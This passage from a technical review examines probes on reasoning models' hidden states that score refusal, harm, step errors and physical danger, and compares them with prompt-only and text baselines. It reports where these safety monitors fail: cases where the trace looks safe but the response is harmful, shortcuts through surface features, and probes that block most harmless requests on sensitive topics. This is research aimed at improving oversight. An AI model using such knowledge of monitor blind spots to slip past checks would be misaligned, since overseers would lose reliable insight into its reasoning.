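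The reasoning that followed seldom changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the answers from one cut, then

$$4q(1-q)$$

is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace.

An average of 0.2 could mean that about 5% of the answers from every cut go against the majority, or that a fifth of the cuts are evenly split and the rest are unanimous. In the second case, a risk head could be useful on the fifth of the traces that would still be undecided.

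Another comparison tested the models with and without thinking. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful. Where thinking changed outcomes, each model either complied more often with harmful requests or refused more harmless ones.

Even when a trace seemed to weigh refusal against compliance, the outcome was usually already settled. In 15% to 34% of traces, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from before each switch and 100 from after it, and found no statistically significant effect for 71% to 92% of the switches. Samples of this size would often miss a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. But at about three quarters of the switches, at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the outcome was nearly settled.

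*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, a study of four open models, found a larger role for the trace. Fixing a particular trace greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused, and in distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine the outcome. The two findings are compatible if the request sets the probability of a refusal and the first few words of the trace usually determine whether the model refuses.

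### Prompt-only probes in a distilled model

A distilled model should then be harder to predict from the prompt alone, and the results in *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fit this. *REACT* studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and counted an output as safe only if a guard model judged both the trace and the answer safe. The table shows the probes' AUROC on 272 StrongREJECT requests and 449 requests based on SORRY-Bench.

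| What the probe reads | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Third token of the trace | 0.714 | 0.676 |
| Fifth token of the trace | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| Prompt and fifth token | 0.747 | 0.699 |

This model's traces most often begin with the five tokens "Okay, so I'm", so even the probe at the fifth token has almost no reasoning in its input. The AUROC on StrongREJECT still rose by 0.10. With this many requests, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so that rise is probably real, but the rise of 0.02 to 0.04 on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance.

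The prompt-only scores are also far below the lowest figure from Ri and colleagues, 0.840. The gap may come from the difference in models, but the experiments also differ in their requests and labels. In *REACT*, a refusal can count as unsafe if the trace before it contains harmful content, and such a label might be harder to predict from the prompt.

### The prompt-only baseline

These results set a minimum standard for a risk head. Suppose that half of all requests lead to a harmful answer 90% of the time, the other half do so 10% of the time, and nothing in the trace changes the odds. A head could then return 0.9 at every step for the first kind of request and 0.1 for the second. Its AUROC for the final answer would be

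$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90,$$

although it has learned nothing about any step. If it can do no better than this, the system could read the score once, before the model starts reasoning, and save itself the trouble of monitoring the trace.

A per-step score therefore has to beat a prompt-only baseline, which is a probe trained on the same labels that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This applies to more than refusals, since *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* found that probes on the input tokens alone can predict a wide range of behaviours in the finished output. The baseline must also be remeasured when the model changes. When Ri and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on safety reasoning from an outside source, the AUROC at the first token was about 0.11 lower.

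A stricter test would sample several traces for each request and compare bad traces only with good traces for the same request. A prompt-only score is the same for every trace of a request, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. SAFE-PRO comes close to such a test with its paired branches, on which its head reached an AUROC of 0.894.

### Following the score through the trace

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) computed a probe's score at every token and studied how it changed in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their probe applies a small neural network to the hidden states at several layers and combines the results. Their preferred version uses max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each internal feature since the start of the prompt.

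The guard model WildGuard labelled each response. The table shows the published AUROC values on WildGuardTest, averaged over the seven models. Template training puts existing labelled messages into a question about whether harmful content is present, which avoids generating new traces.

| Method | Trained on the model's own traces | Trained on templates |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.960 | 0.921 |
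| Average pooling | 0.954 | 0.931 |
| Last token only | 0.855 | 0.705 |

The best language model judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, averaged 0.822 from reading the traces. Like most of the text monitors in Chan and colleagues' experiment, it received instructions but no training on the labels.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that pooling is essential, but its advantage depends heavily on the training data. Max pooling beat the last token by 0.22 when probes were trained on templates and by 0.11 when they were trained on the model's own traces. A template ends with a question about harm, so a last-token probe trained on templates is applied to a different kind of state in an ordinary trace. Most risk heads avoid this mismatch because they are trained on traces without a question.

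An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported that average pooling performed near chance, but in the revised results it performs about as well as max pooling.

Single-token readings are also unstable. They changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, which is enough for a score to cross a fixed threshold and return within a few words. A head that reads only the end of each step would produce fewer readings, but each one could still depend on incidental wording.

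These figures don't separate what the trace adds from what the prompt adds, because the pooled features include both. A probe that only recognised dangerous requests would keep a high score throughout the trace. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues find that harm prediction improves gradually as the probe sees more of the trace, which suggests that the reasoning adds some information.

The hardest cases for any monitor are those where the trace looks safe but the response is harmful. These made up 3% to 12% of the samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes detected only about 40% of the cases where trace and response disagreed. A probe can therefore have an AUROC above 0.9 across all requests and still perform poorly on those where a hidden-state monitor is most needed.

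Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the whole sequence of scores, such as its average, its trend and how often it changed direction. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by an average of 0.217.

Some of those starting scores were worse than guessing. One Gemma-4 probe scored 0.307 on Aegis, another set of harmful requests, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802 without any training on Aegis, a gain of 0.495 over the probe but only 0.109 over the reversed ranking. On WildGuardTest, where the ordinary probes were already good, the gain for the five Qwen and Llama models was only 0.005 to 0.020.

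The same approach was much less accurate at predicting wrong answers in mathematics. The ordinary probes scored 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The classifier that used the sequence of scores nearly reached its best performance after 5% of the trace. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. The probe might also just be detecting hard problems, in which case a baseline given only the prompt would do nearly as well.

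### Is the intermediate answer right?

Other studies suggest that how far the prompt determines the answer depends on the question. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso) found that a linear probe applied just before the reasoning starts can predict an instruction-tuned model's final answer. *Reasoning Theater* compared easy recall questions with difficult multi-step ones, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and found that the final answer could be decoded early, especially on the easy questions. Predicting which answer a model will give is different from predicting whether that answer is right. But if the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins, scoring each step can add little to a prediction made from the prompt.

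Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge the intermediate answers in a reasoning trace. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each attempt and compare it with the true one. They trained separate probes for six reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on four sets of problems.

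For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes on larger models generally scored higher. The probe for a model with 32 billion weights scored above 0.9 on AIME, although that test has only 30 problems.

Before the model had written an answer, the probe predicted whether it would be correct with about 65% accuracy on MATH a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway through and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been more accurate than the probe until almost the end.

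However, accuracy understates the probe's performance because the training loss gives extra weight to wrong answers, which are less common. This weighting helps the probe catch errors but makes it flag more correct answers. AUROC doesn't depend on this trade-off, and it also rose closer to the answer. It is therefore better evidence that the hidden states contain early information about correctness, though some of that information could be about the problem's difficulty.

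In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score is good enough to act on. They ended the reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, final accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer.

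They compared this with always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, which uses only the position in the trace. With a similar number of tokens, the probe reached 87.4% and the fixed rule about 82.5%, so the probe provides useful information beyond position. A prompt-only score might achieve part of the same token saving by stopping early on easy problems, so that comparison would be worth adding.

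### ReProbe and process reward models

Zhang and colleagues' probes judge answers, which may be many steps apart. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) aimed to judge every step. Their probe has fewer than 10 million weights. It is up to about ten times as large as the SAFE-PRO head, but the larger process reward models they tested are 750 to 810 times as large as the probe.

ReProbe works in four stages:

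1. It collects features of every token from the frozen base model. One version uses hidden states from all layers. The other uses attention to the five preceding tokens and the scores of the most likely next tokens.
2. It passes the features through a small transformer of its own, so that information can move between tokens.
3. It averages the resulting vectors over the tokens in the step.
4. A two-layer classifier turns the average into a probability that the step is correct.

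Ni and colleagues replaced ReProbe's transformer with a linear layer that scores each token, and the linear version performed worse. ReProbe can therefore recover information that a linear head would miss, but a good result from ReProbe doesn't show that the information is easy to read from one hidden state.

The training data consist of about 32,000 traces for 10,800 mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues tried two sources of labels, DeepSeek-R1's judgments of each step and the base model's judgments of its own steps. Both judges saw the true answer to the problem, which makes self-annotation easier but could bias either set of labels. Training took 4 hours of GPU time. The paper gives the cost of the labels as 200 dollars in one place and over 2,000 dollars in another.

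The main test used Qwen3-8B, which wrote each step on its own line rather than using its native thinking mode. The probes and most of the reward models were trained on mathematics, so planning problems and general-knowledge questions were outside their training data. DeepSeek-R1 provided the test labels, which agreed with human judgments for 95% of steps on one mathematics dataset and about 90% elsewhere. The table shows PR-AUC for finding incorrect steps. The ReProbe results are for probes that take hidden states as input.

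| Method | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe, labels from the base model | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Best process reward model, about 7 billion weights | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Best uncertainty measure without training | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |

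ReProbe was slightly less accurate than the best reward model on mathematics but more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, and it ran 2.6 to 25 times as fast. A small probe can therefore replace a much larger model with little or no loss of accuracy.

ReProbe's comparison with the reward models is weaker evidence that the hidden states contain information the text lacks. ReProbe was trained on traces from the same model it was tested on, with labels made much like the test labels. The reward models were trained on other data, often with labels from rollouts, and were tested on text from an unfamiliar model. Testing a small text classifier trained on the same 32,000 traces would separate the benefit of hidden states from the benefit of matching data.

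A reward model and ReProbe seem to use partly different information, since combining their scores gave better results than using either alone. Ni and colleagues combined them by fitting a logistic regression to the scores from the reward model and from the ReProbe version that uses attention and next-token scores. On MATH, the combination reached a PR-AUC of 0.613, compared with 0.586 for the reward model and 0.529 for ReProbe.

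In native thinking mode, where each sentence is a step, the results were mixed. ReProbe had the highest overall score on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.447 against 0.427 for the best reward model. On Qwen3-32B, the best reward model scored higher, 0.613 against 0.585 for ReProbe. The difference was largest on GSM8K, where ReProbe scored 0.535 and the reward model 0.930. This is a large failure on an easy mathematics dataset, and the probe was trained on mathematics. Ni and colleagues still describe the overall pattern as the same as in the main test.

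### Choosing among candidate steps

Step scores can also help find a better answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several complete traces for the same problem and the system keeps the one with the best score. In beam search, the system chooses among partial traces as the model writes them. Ni and colleagues kept five partial traces at a time, sampled five next steps for each, and kept the five best-scoring of the 25 candidates.

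Both methods provide a check against the prompt-only baseline, because all the candidates answer the same problem and a score based only on the prompt could not choose between them. Any improvement over a random choice has to come from differences between the traces.

Qwen3-8B averaged 59.8% accuracy across eight datasets with one attempt. Best-of-N selection raised this to 62.8% with the best version of ReProbe and to 61.5% with the best reward models. A perfect selector would have reached 75.8%, based on the average of the individual datasets. ReProbe therefore captured about a fifth of the possible gain, which shows a limited ability to tell good traces from bad ones for the same problem.

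Beam search gave a larger improvement. On the seven datasets Ni and colleagues tested, a single attempt averaged 67.6%, beam search with the better of two reward models averaged 71.6%, and beam search with the best version of ReProbe averaged 76.6%. About half of ReProbe's lead over that reward model comes from GSM8K, where beam search with the reward model scored 80.4%, well below the 95.6% for a single attempt.

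The four ReProbe versions ranged from 70.0% to 76.6% in beam search, and the best version there was not the best in best-of-N. Comparing the best of four probes with the best of two reward models on the test data gives the probe a small advantage.

ReProbe showed no clear benefit over simpler methods in native thinking mode. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised average best-of-N accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. The best reward model reached 63.0%, and a simple score based on the probability of the model's own words, which requires no training, also reached 60.6%.

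### The results side by side

The table gives one main result from each study. For Zhang and colleagues, the model is R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Study and task | Label | Probe | Baseline | Score (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, StrongREJECT | Refusal if reasoning stopped here | Linear, end of sentence | GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | F1 0.691 (0.521) |
| Ri and colleagues, pooled requests | Refusal in the final answer | Linear, first token of the trace | First word only | AUROC 0.897–0.971 (0.499–0.601) |
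| *REACT*, StrongREJECT | Trace and answer both safe | Fifth token of the trace | Prompt only | AUROC 0.750 (0.648) |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues, WildGuardTest | Harmful response | Nonlinear, max pooling | Language model judge | AUROC 0.960 (0.822) |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH | Correct intermediate answer | Linear or small network, end of attempt | None | AUROC 0.84 |
| Ni and colleagues, eight datasets | Correct step | Small transformer, all layers | Process reward model | PR-AUC 0.604 (0.565) |

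The scores can't be ranked against one another, even within the same column, because F1 and PR-AUC depend on how common the target is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if half of the steps are bad, but 0.59 if one in ten is bad. ReProbe's results show a similar effect. Its PR-AUC is higher on planning and general questions than in mathematics, but errors are also much more common in those questions. The score is almost four times the random baseline in mathematics and less than twice the baseline elsewhere.

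AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common the target is, but it does depend on which cases the test includes. Adding obviously harmless requests to a set of harmful ones makes refusals easier to predict, even with the same probe. Probes also differ in the labels they predict, and one that predicts refusals perfectly could still be unable to find an arithmetic mistake.

The gap between a probe and its baseline is more informative than the probe's score alone, but the baselines range from a single word to a language model with 80 billion parameters. *REACT* is the only study in the table that uses the prompt as its baseline, and its probe's input ended before most of the reasoning that a risk head is meant to assess.

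## Do the probes track error or surface features?

A probe can predict errors from surface features that correlate with them, without detecting the errors themselves. Errors are more common in long traces, on hard problems and in some answer formats, and they cluster at certain positions in a trace. Dangerous requests also tend to contain certain words. The hidden state can encode all of these features, and a head that learns to use one of them in training will also do well on a test set where the same correlation holds.

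Position alone can be worth a lot. Suppose half of all steps come early in their traces and 10% of these are faulty, while 30% of the late steps are faulty. A head that returned 0.1 for every early step and 0.3 for every late one would be perfectly calibrated. Late steps make up 75% of the faulty steps and 44% of the sound ones. For a score with only two values,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{high-scoring share of bad steps} - \text{high-scoring share of good steps}),$$

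which gives 0.66 here, although the head has learned only to tell early from late.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a linear probe that told deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart with 100% accuracy at layer 32. The format of the problems explained the whole separation, and the model didn't reason differently about the three kinds. A permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.02%. The test can't catch the effect of format, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the format and the reasoning.

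### Control tasks and selectivity

A head with many weights can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, as in this small example:

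| Word in context | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| "run" in "they run home" | Verb | Adjective |
| "run" in "a long run" | Noun | Adjective |
| "dogs" in "dogs bark" | Noun | Verb |
| "dogs" in "two dogs" | Noun | Verb |

A probe can get the control labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label, because the labels are unrelated to grammar. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

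A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with a middle layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it had far more capacity to memorise. Shrinking the middle layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real labels at 97.2%. Dropout, a common way to prevent memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, didn't reliably help. Hewitt and Liang consider even a few hundred units too many by default, so the SAFE-PRO head, which has 256 units for LLaVA-NeXT, would be a good candidate for a control task.

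Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech. Something similar could explain why Lu and colleagues' step probes already did well at layer 2.

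Reasoning steps rarely repeat word for word, so a control task for a risk head has to assign its random labels by something other than a step's exact wording. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) assigns them by position. Its probe takes a hidden state from a reasoning trace and predicts whether copying it into a run where the same model must answer immediately leads to the right answer. This label differs from step error, but the same control would work for a risk head.

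| Labels the probe learns (AUROC, average of 25 tasks) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels, shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row measures how well the probe can identify a position. Shuffling preserves only the success rate at each position, so the last row shows how little a probe gains from the fact that early states succeed more often. However, shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question. If most states succeed on easy questions and few do on hard ones, a probe could beat both controls by detecting easy questions.

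The averages also obscure the Qwen probe's failure on one task, which asks for judgments about causes. The probe scored only 0.524 on it, slightly less than it scored with a random label for each position.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates an unnatural task, on which even the best possible model can only memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features.

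The more serious problem for risk heads is that high selectivity doesn't rule out spurious features. Suppose a head responds only to the length of a trace, and longer traces go wrong more often. It would score about 0.5 on random labels and keep its usual score on the real ones, so its selectivity would be high. A control task can expose memorisation, but length, difficulty and wording each need a separate test.

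### Removing the effect of length

Residualisation subtracts from the hidden state whatever a known nuisance variable can predict. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied it to prompt length, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 444 programming tasks. The probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model writes any code, and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass the task's tests. About 40% of first attempts passed.

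For each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts the entry $h_k$ from the number of tokens $L$ in the prompt, and subtracted the prediction:

$$\tilde h_k = h_k - (a_k + c_k L).$$

For example, if $a_k$ is 0.5 and $c_k$ is 0.002, the line predicts 1.3 for a 400-token prompt. If the actual entry is 1.6, the probe receives only the remaining 0.3. Di Cicco refitted the lines on the training tasks of each of 50 random splits, so no information from the test tasks could leak into them.

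The raw probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Removing prompt length lowered this to 0.842, and a classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.657. Length therefore predicts success, but the probe must also be using something else.

Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden state leaves any nonlinear effect in place. To check how much this could matter, Di Cicco trained three nonlinear models on prompt length alone. They scored between 0.642 and 0.657, so length couldn't explain the score of 0.842 even if the remaining hidden state still contained the exact length.

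The drop of 0.039 could overstate or understate how much of the signal came from length. It would be an overstatement if harder tasks have longer descriptions, because subtracting length would then also remove some information about difficulty. It would be an understatement if the probe made up for the loss by relying more on another feature correlated with length.

A bigger gap in the evidence is task difficulty. The tasks range from easy to hard, so a probe that recognised the hard ones could score well without any information about the code the model was going to write. The data contain only one first attempt per task, so we can't compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same task. The result is good evidence that the model's state helps forecast failure, but it isn't evidence that the state reflects any particular mistake, because none had occurred yet.

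The same method has to cover more variables for a risk head. One could model each entry of the hidden state as a linear function of the step's number, its length and the number of tokens so far, fitting the coefficients on the training traces.

### A right and a wrong answer to the same question

Another approach is to give the nuisance variables to a baseline classifier and measure how much the hidden states add. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-weight model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The main task was a set of synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement that is true, false or undecidable. A linear probe used the hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, in answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. It predicted whether the answer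 would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words.

That baseline contains no information about the question, so Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions with six question features added to the baseline, including the length of the prompt, the number of reasoning steps the proof needs and the correct option.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
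|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

A few simple features did as well as the 24,576 numbers from the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the simple features raised AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Most of the probe's apparent lead in the first test came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

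Compressing the inputs can also leave the surface features with almost no weight in a combined classifier. In earlier versions of the paper, Kirin compressed the hidden states and surface features together before training the classifier. Because there were so few surface features, they kept only about 0.01% of the weight in one dataset, so the combined classifier was really just the hidden-state probe. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the surface features solves this.

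Kirin's better test controls for question difficulty by taking one right and one wrong answer to the same question and checking which one the probe scores as more likely to be right. A probe that detected only question difficulty would be right half the time. The actual probe ranked 74% of 73 held-out pairs correctly (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline that used token probabilities and question features. The probe therefore responds to something in the answer itself.

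Kirin's probe may be responding to how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of all 237 pairs, including those from the training questions, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. Kirin scored each pair with a probe trained on other questions. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the wrong answer concluded earlier, but only 52% of the rest. A probe that detects hurried answers is useful if they tend to be wrong, but it would miss a mistake in a careful answer.

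Much of the signal was also present in the visible text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly from the same 48 tokens. The probe's result has also not replicated so far in the other settings tested. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

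Kirin also found that answer length and timing can bias the data before training starts. With a limit of 224 tokens, only 60.6% of the GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong had been cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on those labels would learn to recognise long solutions. In an older version of the logic test, the probe read everything up to the line marked as the final answer. But 56% of the readable answers had already given the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might have been checking a finished answer when it seemed to be forecasting one.

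### Right and wrong versions of one step

Two answers to the same question still differ in length, wording and timing. Keeping the prefix fixed and changing only the step is a better test of a claim about a single step. In the pens example, the two versions would be "Four packs cost 8 euros" and "Four packs cost 6 euros", each after the sentence about twelve pens making four packs. Both have the same difficulty, position and length, apart from small differences in how the numbers split into tokens.

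The design of *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) can supply such pairs. The paper generates problems from templates with two to four steps of calculation and inserts a known error at a chosen step. The errors include adding 1 to the correct value, using the wrong operator, confusing hours with minutes and multiplying the result by 10. The dataset marks later steps that inherit the error, so researchers can separate a head's response to a false step from its response to a correct calculation with a false input.

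Adding 1 is the hardest of these errors to detect from surface features, because the false value still looks plausible. But an inserted error may be a number the model would almost never write. A head could then do well by detecting low probability, so the baseline needs to include the probability the model gives to that number. It would also be worth testing the model's own mistakes, which may not have low probability.

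### Physical danger without danger words

Similar problems arise when the label is harm. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, PRISM, to recognise dangerous instructions for household robots. On SafeAgentBench, a set of 600 such instructions, PRISM was 86.2% accurate with a model of three billion weights, compared with 79.8% for a classifier based only on word frequencies. Some dangers can be recognised from the wording alone. The word "break", for example, appears in 34 of the openly dangerous instructions and in one safe one.

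Wang and colleagues wrote PhysicalSafetyBench-1K, a set of 1,000 pairs of similar safe and unsafe instructions, to make wording a less useful cue. The unsafe instructions avoid words like "burn", "shock" and "poison", and are dangerous only because of what would physically happen, for example when someone puts a metal fork in a microwave. PRISM was 99.6% accurate on this set.

Such a high score is suspicious because the remaining words can still predict the label even without danger words. If "metal" appears mostly in the unsafe half of the pairs, a probe can learn to detect that word instead of the physics.

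A revised version of the paper uses a stricter test that combines 48 household objects with 38 places to put them. It keeps 650 combinations, in which every object and every place occurs with both labels, safe and unsafe. A metal fork, for instance, might be unsafe in a microwave and safe in a drawer. Several phrasings of each combination bring the total to 10,000 instructions. As a control, Wang and colleagues gave each combination a random label, keeping the same balance, much as Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label.

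| AUROC | Random split | Combinations kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.905 | 0.718 |
| PRISM with physics-free labels | 0.735 | 0.398 |
| Word frequencies | 0.497 | 0.254 |

A random split puts the same combinations in both training and testing, with different phrasings. The probe could reach 0.735 on meaningless labels by memorising combinations, so a large part of the 0.905 may not reflect physical danger. Keeping whole combinations out of training prevents this memorisation, and PRISM still reached 0.718.

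The scores below 0.5 in the last column are a side effect of the balancing. If an object occurs in two safe and two unsafe combinations, holding out an unsafe one leaves two safe and one unsafe in the training data. A classifier that relies on the object will then lean towards "safe" for the held-out unsafe combination. The same effect applies to the physics-free control, so 0.398 is a fairer reference than 0.5.

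PRISM's lead over it is good evidence that the hidden states contain some information about how object and place interact. Wang and colleagues chose the layer using random splits, so 0.718 may be slightly too high. The probe is also far from a reliable safety check. On a test subset of 2,000 instructions, it missed 31.0% of the unsafe ones and flagged 34.9% of the safe ones.

### Can one part of the input give away the label?

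When a model accepts images, a probe has another possible shortcut, which is to judge safety from the image alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited five public benchmarks in which safety is supposed to depend on both the image and the request. In one of them, MSSBench, all 578 images appear with more than one request, but each image has the same label every time. A probe that has seen an image in training can therefore ignore the request. On new images from MSSBench and another benchmark, VSCBench, probes given only the image still had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90.

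Pairing each photograph with a harmless and a harmful request prevents a probe from predicting the label from the image alone, but it lets the text determine the label. On 198 such pairs, a probe given the text and a blank grey picture scored 0.9645, slightly higher than the 0.9390 of a probe given the text and the real photograph.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues then crossed two scenes with two kinds of request, so that only one of the four combinations is unsafe:

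| Scene | "How do I serve this?" | "Describe this dish." |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Unsafe | Safe |

A rule that uses only the picture gives both requests about spoiled food the same score. At best, the unsafe case ties with a safe one for first place, so the rule ranks it first 50% of the time. The same is true of a rule that uses only the text. AUROC over all the cases penalizes these rules much less. Within one group, the picture rule can score the unsafe case equal to one safe case and above the other two, for an average of (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83. A probe could therefore have an AUROC of 0.83 while ignoring the request.

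Linear probes with access to both inputs ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups with Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% with SmolVLM2-2.2B, which rules out a shortcut through either input alone. But probes that used hidden states from two separate runs, one with only the image and one with only the text, still reached 93.0% and 85.9% on the same models. A probe that adds 1 for a hazardous scene and 1 for a request to act would score the four cases in a group 2, 1, 1 and 0, ranking the unsafe one first. The probe can therefore combine the two signals itself, even if the model never combines them.

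The audit also shows that the way researchers split the data affects the results. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues split MSSBench by request, 58.5% of its records shared an image across the training and test sets. One probe caught 88.0% of the unsafe cases under this split, but only 29.9% when the test images were new. Under the split by request, looking up the image's file size was enough to recover every label.

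SAFE-PRO's paired branches rule out shortcuts through the prompt, but not through the wording of the continuation.

### Dangerous topics and harmless requests

A request to analyse malware after an attack can use mostly the same words as a request to deploy it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart.

Five probes, each on a different model of 7 to 32 billion parameters, learned to separate openly harmful requests from ordinary ones. On broad test sets of such requests, their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. When Schwarz applied them unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and a similar form, their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

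The thresholds failed worse than the rankings. With thresholds set on the broad data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. They had blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A low false-alarm rate on a general test set can therefore be a poor guide to how often probes will block harmless requests from people who work on sensitive topics.

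Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, but a single threshold can still fail to separate harmful from harmless requests across pairs. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the 0.6 also blocks the harmless 0.8. Even after Schwarz refitted the thresholds on matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless requests blocked) was 23% to 33% on held-out pairs.

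Changing the classifier without changing the training data mostly reduced false alarms at the expense of missing more harmful requests. Other source-trained probes blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs for the three models tested. The hidden states contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the probes could fit the broad training data largely without using it.

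A classifier based on word frequencies also reached 0.955 when trained on the matched pairs, and adding hidden states did not measurably improve text-only predictions there. Matching topics removes one shortcut but may leave others in the phrasing. Schwarz also tested how superficial edits to a request affect the score on one model, but the edits changed how much of the request the probe could read, so their effect is hard to interpret.

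For a risk head, the equivalent of a harmless partner is a step that discusses a hazard in order to avoid it, such as a warning never to mix bleach with acid.

### Isn't difficulty a legitimate predictor?

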